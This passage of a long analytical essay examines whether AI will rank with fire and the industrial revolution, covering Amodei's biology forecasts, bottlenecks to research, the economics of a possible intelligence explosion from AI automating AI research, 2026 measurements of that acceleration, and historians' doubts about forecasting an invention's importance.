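The five to ten years would start once "powerful AI" exists, which Amodei defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies. In 2024, he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. Today's models can prove famous theorems, which was part of his definition, but they did not meet the standard of an ordinary employee in Epoch AI's trial, so the five to ten years have probably not begun.

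Amodei's forecast depends mainly on a claim about how biology advances. He estimates that more than half of its progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks that many more talented researchers could raise this rate at least tenfold. The same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and many of their projects had little money. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

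Faster thinking alone could not produce a tenfold gain. If half of research time is spent waiting for experiments, even instant thinking would only double the pace. To go ten times faster, researchers would have to cut the waiting to less than a tenth of the time research now takes. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on AI needing fewer experiments, running more of them in parallel, or inventing quicker ones. He expects some of each, but doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments depend on the results of others.

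CRISPR is his main example of a discovery that came late. He says biologists had known about it in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. A cleverer researcher might well have seen it sooner. But the delay was not only due to a lack of ingenuity, because biologists spent part of that time finding out by experiment what CRISPR does in bacteria.

Amodei argues that many human trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need huge trials to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, and he thinks other drugs that work very well could take about a year from start to finish. But the vaccines are a favourable example, because so many people catch the disease during a pandemic that researchers can quickly tell whether a vaccine protects them.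 Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease have to wait years to see who gets it.

Treatments for ageing are even harder to test. Amodei admits that scientists might double the human lifespan within his five to ten years without anyone knowing it yet. He hopes for reliable biomarkers, measurable signs of ageing that would let researchers judge a treatment early. But someone would first have to show that these signs predict how long people live, which also takes time. Longer life matters most for AI's rank because it is probably AI's best chance of changing human bodies as much as fire did, but it is also one of the slowest benefits to confirm.

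Amodei compares his forecast with what people would have achieved without AI by about 2100. On that comparison, AI brings forward discoveries that people would have made anyway. This would save many millions of people who would otherwise die waiting for those discoveries, even though it may seem to lower AI's rank. If research also stayed ten times faster, the gap between a world with AI and one without it would keep growing.

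Amodei's dates look too optimistic, but his broader argument is hard to dismiss. He expects the limits to hold AI back at first, but he thinks AI will later find ways around many of them, for instance by replacing some animal tests with better tests on cells. This contradicts the claim that more intelligence does little to relax the limits, at least over several decades. The doubters would need to show that the limits stay in place even when very able researchers try to remove them.

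### A lone genius, a million experts and other apes

The world's best chemist, alone on an island, would know exactly how to make ammonia, but she would have no natural gas, steel or help, so she would spend her days looking for food. An average engineer at a fertiliser plant makes more ammonia in an hour than she would in her life. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to a person together with their tools, culture and companions. They would say that even the chemist's intelligence changed when she lost these.

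The island example shows how much a person's surroundings matter, but it doesn't show that extra intelligence adds little. That would require comparing two people in the same surroundings. If the chemist joined the engineer at the plant, she might well design a better plant. The powerful AI Amodei describes also isn't cut off like someone on an island, because it can order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people over the internet.

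A month's wait for a cell culture would feel like more than eight years to a million experts who think a hundred times faster than people, the top of Amodei's range. They could read and plan for a while, but they would soon have little left to work out until the result came. They would learn far more from a million different cultures, but growing those would take a great many laboratories.

Amodei compares adding intelligence when something else is scarce to hiring more pilots for an air force that has run out of planes, which doesn't help much. But pilots can't design planes, whereas a million experts could design cheaper laboratories and find investors to pay for them. Intelligence is unusual because it can help supply whatever else is scarce. Somebody would still have to build the laboratories, so the experts would still be limited by what Jones calls weak links, but there is no reason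 to think they would be stuck with today's laboratories for long.

People who expect a lot from AI often compare humans with chimpanzees. We are more intelligent and far more powerful, so a machine much more intelligent than us might be more powerful still. Doubters can answer that early humans had brains much like ours but lived as scattered foragers for hundreds of thousands of years. Most of our power came later, as people built on what earlier generations had learned.

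Yet chimpanzees had just as long and accumulated very little knowledge. Human intelligence made the accumulation possible, even if the benefits took a long time to appear. Foragers were already well ahead of chimpanzees before farming began, having reached every continent except Antarctica. AI would not have to repeat the slow accumulation, since it starts with much of what people have written down, and developers can copy whatever one system learns to all the others.

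Comparing humans with chimpanzees can't show how much a further step in intelligence would add. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It's companion material to a book on the dangers of such machines, uses human history instead. It argues that groups of people have repeatedly made good use of fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning. This is better evidence because it compares people with people. But the winning groups also had ships, weapons and organisation, so it is hard to say how much of their success came from thinking better.

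### Why mathematics is the easiest case

Mathematics requires almost nothing but thought. A proof needs no patients, steel or planning permission, and a program such as Lean can check it without waiting for events in the outside world. Neither premise of the doubters' argument applies here. If AI was going to surpass people anywhere, mathematics was a likely place, and much of it seems to be like chess in Narayanan's classification.

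The mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence that machines can outthink people on problems that had gone unsolved for generations. They are much weaker evidence about medicine or energy, where a correct idea still has to be tested and put into practice. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against inferring broad abilities from excellent performance on one type of task. Even if AI reasoned about biology as well as it does about numbers, it would still have to wait for cells to grow and respond in experiments.

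Some problems fall between mathematics and medicine because people have already collected the data. AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from many thousands of shapes that biologists had worked out in the laboratory over decades. Amodei calls it a "proof of principle" for what AI can do in biology, and it is a good one, because AlphaFold did much better than physicists' years of careful modelling. But it also shows how much AI's success can depend on past experiments. AI will probably advance fastest where large collections of good measurements already exist.

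Counting major advances in biology would test the doubters' view better than another theorem would. Amodei's estimate implies that if biology now gets about one major new tool or insight a year, it should get about ten a year once powerful AI exists. If AI becomes that capable and the number stays near one for a decade, the doubters will have been right about what holds biology back.

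## Whether AI that improves AI would break the pattern

A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, but much of AI research is writing and testing software, which AI already does well. If AI could do all of that research, it could repeatedly improve itself (recursive self-improvement), which might cause a very fast rise in ability that researchers call an intelligence explosion.

Most of the doubters' evidence comes from earlier technologies such as the steam engine, which could not design a better version of itself. Narayanan himself now makes an exception for recursive self-improvement. In earlier remarks, which the technology publisher O'Reilly quotes, he did not expect it to be "an exception to these patterns". He still isn't very worried about it, but anyone who relies on his framework now needs a separate reason to think that an intelligence explosion is unlikely or would change little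 outside the laboratory.

### Good's machine and Chalmers's premises

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

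In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers turned this into an argument with premises, roughly as follows:

1. People will build AI that is at least as intelligent as they are.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any person, because people or machines can extend the method that produced the first.
3. More intelligent AI is better at designing AI, so repeating this step will lead to AI as far above us as we are above mice.

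Chalmers allowed that a disaster, or a decision to stop, could prevent all this.

The third premise is the hardest to defend. Suppose each generation of AI designs a successor that is 10% better. After fifty generations, AI is 117 times as good as it was at the start. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, AI never gets more than about 21% better. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, so Good overstated the case when he said that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers recognised that the argument also depends on a gain in intelligence bringing a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines.

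### Why research gets harder

The best evidence against that assumption comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared growth with the research effort behind it and found that the productivity of American research halves about every 13 years. The country must double its research effort that often to keep growth steady. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

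In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses findings like these to argue that accelerating growth seldom lasts long, because people find the easy improvements first and some slow part of the process eventually holds back the rest. He also points out that computing power has grown exponentially while performance at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting has improved only steadily. So even if machines improved their own hardware and software very quickly, their abilities might rise much more slowly.

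In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), AI researcher François Chollet argues that science is already a self-improving system, since it produced the computers and instruments that scientists now use. It also employs far more people than it used to, yet in his view it has advanced at a roughly constant pace. He concludes that bottlenecks and diminishing returns stop self-improving systems from improving explosively.

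Chollet's rule has at least one large exception. The feedback loop between population and ideas that Kremer described sped up for thousands of years, and it ended because birth rates fell, not because ideas ran short.

The economists' findings are also less decisive than they look. Over about forty years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled some twenty times, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. So each doubling of research effort came with nearly five doublings of the transistor count. In the whole economy, income per person takes about 35 years to double at 2% growth, and research effort doubles nearly three times in that period, so each doubling of effort brings little more than a third of a doubling in income. Research got harder in both cases, but if chips had been able to do the research on chips, their gains could have more than supplied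 the extra effort needed, while the gains in the whole economy were too small to do the same.

Thorstad can answer that twice as many transistors don't make a machine twice as intelligent. He is right, but intelligence has no natural unit, so whether its growth looks fast or slow depends partly on the scale used. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points, whatever the starting level. This is the steady gain from exponential growth that Thorstad describes. An intelligence explosion depends on how much each extra point speeds up research, which the index alone doesn't measure.

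### When each gain pays for the next

Ideas get harder to find, so progress speeds up only if each gain in AI ability raises research output by more than the work needed for the next gain rises. Suppose a new model raises research output by 10%. If the next equally large improvement needs 8% more work, it takes slightly less time than the last one. If it needs 12% more, it takes slightly longer. Repeated many times, this small difference determines whether progress keeps speeding up or keeps slowing down.

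Economists usually write the condition in terms of software efficiency, *A*, which is the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do. In the standard model,

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ / *A*^β,

where *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, as thousands of similar AI systems might. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate then changes in line with *A*^(λ − β), so it keeps rising only if λ is larger than β. In other words, λ/β, the return to research, has to be above 1.

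Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that researchers can estimate this return by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. The table shows what would happen in each case if AI did all the research, the first doubling of efficiency took six months and λ were 1.

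| | Return of 0.83 (chess) | Return of 1.89 (language models) |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 6.9 months | 4.3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 21.5 months | 10 days |
| All ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain | 10 years | 21 months |

With the chess figure, progress slows, though a thousandfold gain in ten years would still be remarkable. The philosopher Toby Ord also allows that self-improvement could bring important growth without being explosive. With the language-model figure, the doublings speed up until a limit outside the equation, such as the physics of the chips, stops them.

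The language-model estimate seems more relevant than the chess one, but neither is precise. The plausible range is 0.53 to 1.12 for chess and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and both estimates cover periods when people did nearly all the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. If so, the first systems to fully automate AI research could produce far better ones within months.

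Tadepalli doubts an assumption behind most such estimates, that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. That assumption implies that some number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore requires both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it gets out of each chip to improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the people doing the remaining tasks limit progress, and if it only takes on new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work.

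For an explosion, each of these returns has to be above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. It does show that the historical evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

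### Whether chips would hold AI back

Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that AI researchers run on. These researchers would also need chips to test their ideas, because testing an idea often means training an AI model.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power, known as the elasticity of substitution. They looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more a company shifts its spending towards the cheaper input, the higher the elasticity appears to be.

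Whitfill and Wu's first model measures raw computing power and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. An intelligence explosion is then possible if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. Their second model measures how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Each experiment needs more computing power as those AI models grow. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically no different from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

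The data can't show which model is right, partly because they include only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its main models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong but the true ratio stayed constant, the error would matter little. If the true ratio changed over the decade, the second result could be badly wrong.

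The two models suggest that, to break the pattern, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller experiments. If researchers could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many on the same chips. But a single improvement of this kind would only postpone the shortage of chips in the second model.

AI could also help to pay for more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine the feedback loop within AI research with a wider one, in which better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In their model, growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point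 where the equations give infinite growth. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough.

This is a serious challenge to the doubters, because neither loop has to be strong enough alone. But the simulation assumes that AI can already do all software research. Building chip factories and power stations also takes time, and people can refuse to have them nearby. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

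### What the measurements of 2026 show

AI now speeds up the work of the people who build it, but the estimated gains are smaller for productivity than for code output, and smaller still for overall progress in AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–25. In the spring, its staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Progress in AI at the company may be only about twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an outside assessment. These figures cover different periods, but the drop from eight to two would be expected if writing code was only one of several things holding research back.

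METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is hard to check. The evaluators say that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Even a doubling of speed doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it could if each extra point on the Epoch index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required research to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the shortfall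 larger.

This is the best available reason to think that no explosion had started by the summer of 2026. But the calculation averages over more than a year, and AI's help with research has grown quickly. If research productivity only doubled, but the whole increase came over the last five points, then each of those points raised productivity by about 15%, which is right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep growing, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

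Tom Davidson, lead author on the simulation study, draws a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He says the assessment strongly changed his view of how soon AI will automate AI research, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that an explosion will follow. He thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strictest claims about computing bottlenecks, but not the claim that bottlenecks will appear later. His caution fits the economists' weak-link formula, in which free labour could double the speed of research but raise it no further.

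Two other findings come from METR, which made the assessment. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the length of the tasks AI can complete, which are mostly software tasks, is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though the task lengths themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

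Growth with a constant doubling time doesn't require a feedback loop, but a loop strong enough to cause explosive growth would keep shortening the doubling time. The doubling time for METR's time horizons has shortened, from 196 days over the period 2019–2025 to 131 days since 2023 and about 110 now, but this could have other causes. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, credits reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies had been spending much more on it, and the post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of their computing. By November 2026 there was no sign of a slowdown. There was no clear acceleration during the year either, because the post had already measured growth of about tenfold a year, equivalent to doubling about every 110 days.

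The other METR finding concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. "Loss" measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published its own record of loss, measured on its internal code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published the same month, METR calculates that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Based on the usual relationship between computing and loss, the decline should have slowed.

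This is better evidence of acceleration than the task lengths, because it compares the rate of progress before and after a particular time. The timing also fits a feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues note that in the six months to July, the share of OpenAI's research computing that went to AI coding inside the company grew a hundredfold. But better data, more chips or a new method devised by people could also have lowered the loss. The record also comes from one company and one kind of text. To establish that a loop was responsible, OpenAI would have to show how much of the gain came from AI's own research, and how much would remain with the same number of chips.

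### An explosion confined to software

AI could also improve very quickly at AI research without improving nearly as much at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A loop in which AI improves AI needs only the narrow ones. They think AI is more likely to speed up first at work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, while improving slowly at messier work.

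METR's tests fit this picture. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes a stronger claim from Chollet, that AI "cannot operate without supervision". That is now too strong for mathematics, but still seems fair for the work in Epoch AI's trial.

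Weak judgement could stop the loop of AI improving AI, as well as limit its effects, because choosing what to research is part of AI research. Suppose a training run has two stages that each take half of the computing, and AI finds ways to make only one of them more efficient. Even if that stage needed no computing at all, the run would still need half as much as before, so its efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a "growth spurt".

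In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect growth from AI self-improvement to follow an S-shaped curve. In principle, self-improvement could make growth accelerate towards infinity, but in finite systems some obstacle usually slows it long before then. They say nobody knows where the curve would flatten for AI. If it flattened just above the level of the best human researchers, AI might speed up science for decades without any dramatic break. If it flattened far above that level, the comparison with steam and electricity would be of little use.

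The outside limits that Narayanan and Kapoor stress, such as laws, are a good reason to expect a delay between rapid AI self-improvement in the laboratory and a change in ordinary life. But they don't show that the change would be small. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think no one can usefully predict what would happen once AI has advanced far beyond today's systems.

### How far forecasts differ

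Informed people disagreed widely about this in November 2026, though some had moved towards expecting rapid change. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had warned against confusing intelligence with power, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, which is good evidence about the parts of AI research that a computer can check, but weaker evidence about choosing what to study.

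Ege Erdil, one of the researchers behind the chess estimate, expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Other forecasts concern slightly different events. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system will be able to build its own successor without help. In August 2025 METR asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely it was that effective computing, which combines chips with better algorithms, would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Clark's forecast could come true without an intelligence explosion, because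 each improvement might still be harder to make than the last.

These numbers are personal judgements, mostly from people who work on AI or write about it for a living. Even so, Erdil's estimate is awkward for anyone who treats the history of earlier technologies as a safe guide. He is on the cautious side of this debate, yet he gives a one-in-five chance that the exception Narayanan allows for will arrive within about two years.

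## Whether an invention's rank can be known in advance

People who have studied the same measurements disagree by more than a decade about when AI will automate its own development. Some doubters conclude that nobody can say how AI will rank among inventions. They distrust Pichai's comparison with fire and, to be consistent, should also distrust anyone who is sure that AI will rank below the railway.

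### Belief and doubt, strong and weak

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, think the dispute is less about AI than about how people believe history works. They ask why people expect AI to transform society, and set aside whether it will do good or harm. They find a strong and a weak form of each view.

| | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Believers | The transformation is inevitable (Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil) | It is likely, if certain conditions hold (Nick Bostrom) |
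| Doubters | Nobody can usefully forecast so far ahead (Margaret Boden, Daron Acemoglu) | Forecasting is possible, but believers use the wrong curve (Theodore Modis) |

In 1983 Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, was more confident that a transformation would come than about how it would happen. He wrote that the process "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important". Ten years later he added that superhuman machines would give their owners such an advantage that rivals would do anything to build them first. Bostrom, a philosopher, set the conditions that current trends in technology continue and that superintelligence is possible. He thought both would probably hold but that nobody could guarantee either.

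"Strong" means something different for each side. Strong believers claim to know the future, while strong doubters say nobody can. The scheme has no obvious place for someone certain that AI will never matter much, though that forecast is as bold as Vinge's.

Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions that they think science cannot settle:

1. Can anything that isn't biological be intelligent, and could we tell if it was?
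2. How far back should forecasters look for patterns, and how far ahead can they predict?
3. Will innovation speed up, carry on steadily or stagnate?

They reduce the third question to whether ideas remove bottlenecks faster than new bottlenecks appear. If ideas are faster, progress speeds up. If bottlenecks are faster, progress stagnates, and if the rates match, it stays steady.

### Who has to prove what

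Fisher and Severini argue that believers carry the heavier burden of proof because they need a favourable answer to all three questions. Strong believers must also be certain of each answer. If someone gives each favourable answer an 80% chance and treats the three as independent, the chance of getting all three is only 51%.

But AI could rank with the industrial revolution without all three. As Searle's Chinese room suggests, a machine's answers could be just as useful even if it understood nothing. The industrial revolution raised British growth only gradually, so AI could match it without runaway acceleration. Fisher and Severini describe the burden on people who expect human-level AI soon and ever faster progress after it, which is a much larger claim.

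Doubters who are sure that AI will never reach the top rank must also believe that it won't greatly raise growth, lengthen lives, open up new energy sources or successfully take over its own development. If each of these failures has an 80% chance, and they too are independent, the chance that AI fails at all four is only 41%. Neither calculation should be taken literally, since the same abilities would help with all of these things, but they show that either side can make the other's position look improbable by dividing it into enough steps.

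The doubters' better reason for putting the burden of proof on believers is that inventions of the highest rank are extremely rare. People have made many thousands of inventions, and perhaps three belong with fire and farming. Someone who knew only that AI was a new invention should bet heavily against its joining them. But we know much more than that, including that AI can do research, which no earlier invention could.

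The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, defends a broader presumption against change. He calls the expectation that tomorrow will be more or less like today "easily the best bet that any human being can ever make". He is right about a single day. At 2% annual growth, average income rises by about 0.005% a day, which nobody would notice, but it grows sevenfold in a century. A Lancashire weaver who made deBoer's bet every morning from 1780 to 1880 would have been right nearly every time, but would not have predicted the industrial revolution.

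The burden of proof should probably grow with a person's confidence, whichever side they take. Vinge then has a heavy burden, while someone who gives AI a one-in-five chance of ranking with industry has almost none. Anyone who puts that chance at one in a thousand also has a case to make.

### Two curves that failed

The American historian Henry Adams made one of the earliest forecasts of runaway progress. He noticed that coal output kept doubling, and in 1904 he proposed a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. Fisher and Severini quote his prediction that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

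Adams explained his dates in a 1909 essay, *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. He assumed that history passes through phases, and that the length of each in years is the square root of the one before:

1. The mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900.
2. The electric phase would last √300, or about 17 years, until 1917.
3. The final phase would last √17, or about four years, and thought would reach its limit in 1921.

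If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the later phases would take about 20 and 4.5 years, giving a date of 2025. The predicted end of history therefore moves by about a century depending on when Adams thought one phase had finished. The rule also gives different answers in different units. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60, so the electric phase would last five years instead of 17. Adams had borrowed the form of a physical law, but nothing in history followed it.

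A forecast by Modis, one of the doubters, also failed. He expects anything under competitive pressure to follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and finally levels off. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) applied this to internet use, which had reached 68% of people in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% elsewhere. He concluded that the boom was over and that the rest of the world would wait a couple of decades for significant growth. According to Fisher and Severini, his curve levelled off at about 72%, though he said the figure was only notional.

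Americans passed that level within two years. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026) puts use among adults at 74% in 2007 and 97% in 2026. Modis's forecast for the rest of the world was even less accurate, because the growth he expected to be delayed by two decades happened during them. *Year in review 2025*, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU), reports that 6 billion people, about three-quarters of the world, were online that year. Even if that included everyone in the United States and Europe, more than two-thirds of people elsewhere were online too.

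For a while, though, his American forecast looked respectable. Use stayed between 74% and 76% from 2007 to 2010, and an observer could easily have mistaken that plateau for a ceiling. But in 2005, 83% of adults under 30 were already online, compared with only 28% of those aged 65 or over, so use would rise as the younger users aged and stayed online. By 2026, 89% of the oldest group used the internet.

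S-curves are hard to use for forecasting because the early part of the curve says almost nothing about the ceiling. The usual formula for one is

*y* = *L* / (1 + *b*e^(−*kt*)),

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate, *t* is time and *b* sets the starting level. The table compares two S-curves with exponential growth that never levels off. All three start at 1 with almost the same growth rate (*k* = 0.5).

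| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| 12 | 80 | 288 | 403 |
| 20 | 99.6 | 957 | 22,026 |

In year 4 the three curves differ by less than the error in most historical data. By year 20 the highest is more than 200 times the lowest. Modis and Kurzweil argued for years about this kind of problem. Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but says a new one then takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He thinks he and Modis disagree only about when the levelling off will come, which early data can't show.

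Internet use has a known maximum, since no more than 100% of people can go online. The share of people who use AI has the same maximum, but nobody knows of one for what AI can do or what an economy can produce. Fisher and Severini point out that anyone who fits an S-curve to the whole of history has assumed a limit that the curve was supposed to reveal.

These are only two failures, and other forecasts have been much more accurate. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades, roughly as predicted, and Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI's abilities was impressively accurate. But both forecasts were about what machines would be able to do. Forecasters have been worse at predicting how much an ability will change people's lives, which determines an invention's rank.

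### Judging inventions by their use

The historian David Edgerton (2008), in *The Shock of the Old*, argues that people judge technologies by their novelty and promise when they should look at how people use them over time. In 2004, for example, newspapers around the world celebrated a ten-second flight by NASA's X-43A at seven times the speed of sound, although pilots had flown the X-15 at 6.7 times the speed of sound in the 1960s. The X-43A even took off under the wing of a B-52 that NASA had used for the X-15.

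Ranking technologies by how much people use them over time gives an unfamiliar order. Steam power mattered more in 1900 than in 1800, and Britain burned more coal in the 1950s than in the 1850s. Since the late 1960s, factories have made many more bicycles than cars each year. Edgerton thinks that horses contributed more to Nazi conquest than the V-2 rocket did, and that nuclear power and rockets may have made the world poorer once all their costs are counted.

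Like Fogel, he measures an invention's importance by how much better it is than the best alternative, not just by how many people use it. Paper clips are everywhere, but without them people would use staples. He also doubts the standard list of general-purpose technologies. It includes the steam engine, but he asks why it doesn't list the heat engine instead, which would add petrol and diesel engines. If electricity includes radio and computers, it is hard to separate from information technology. An invention's rank depends partly on how much people include under its name, and AI could mean a language model alone or also the chips, data centres and software around it.

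Edgerton's method of ranking inventions by their use works well for old ones, but it can't rank a new one, because the use hasn't happened yet. He notes that use typically peaks decades after the invention. His history is therefore a strong argument against announcing either that AI is epochal or that it isn't.

Edgerton has applied it to AI. In December 2017 he told a House of Lords committee that talk of AI as a "fourth industrial revolution" had a long history. The American sociologist Harry Elmer Barnes had expected a fourth one in 1948, based on atomic energy and supersonic flight. In the 1960s Barnes decided that the fourth had begun in 1935 and that a fifth was under way. Edgerton also read out a 1963 speech in which Harold Wilson, soon to be prime minister, credited computers with memory and judgement "far beyond the capacity of any human being". Edgerton said people should assume,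 unless there was evidence to the contrary, that most such talk was "reheated nonsense from a hundred years ago", according to the transcript published by the UK Parliament.

This was sensible advice in 2017. The mathematician Laplace's rule of thumb puts the chance of success after *n* failures and no successes at 1/(*n* + 2). If people had announced ten technological revolutions and none had come, the next would have about an 8% chance of coming. That low figure is a starting point for someone who hasn't yet looked at the technology. Edgerton allowed for evidence to the contrary, and there is now quite a lot. Wilson's claim was false of 1963 computers, which could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis or rewritten half a million lines of code.

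Lee Vinsel (2026), a scholar of technology studies, called the spread of AI so far normal and even boring in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to historians in November 2026. He says hype leads people to experiment, a few early adopters show what is possible, and everyone else waits until a tool is obviously useful. People trust their own experience more than the hype, and they stop using things that don't work. Vinsel says the biggest uncertainty about a new technology is usually how useful it is, which also affects how large its effect will be. He is a slow adopter himself, but says we now know that AI is useful for historical research.

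That fairly describes how people decide, but inventions of very different rank can spread in the same way. Hype, experiment and imitation led Americans to take up the internet, and probably also kitchen gadgets that they never used again.

Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, objects to the question itself. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), she rejects both the story that superintelligence will destroy us and Narayanan and Kapoor's story that AI is normal. She thinks both treat the future as settled, whether as doom or as steady progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that the interests of companies and the military shaped industrial automation in post-war America. She thinks AI's future depends on power, and that people can refuse it.

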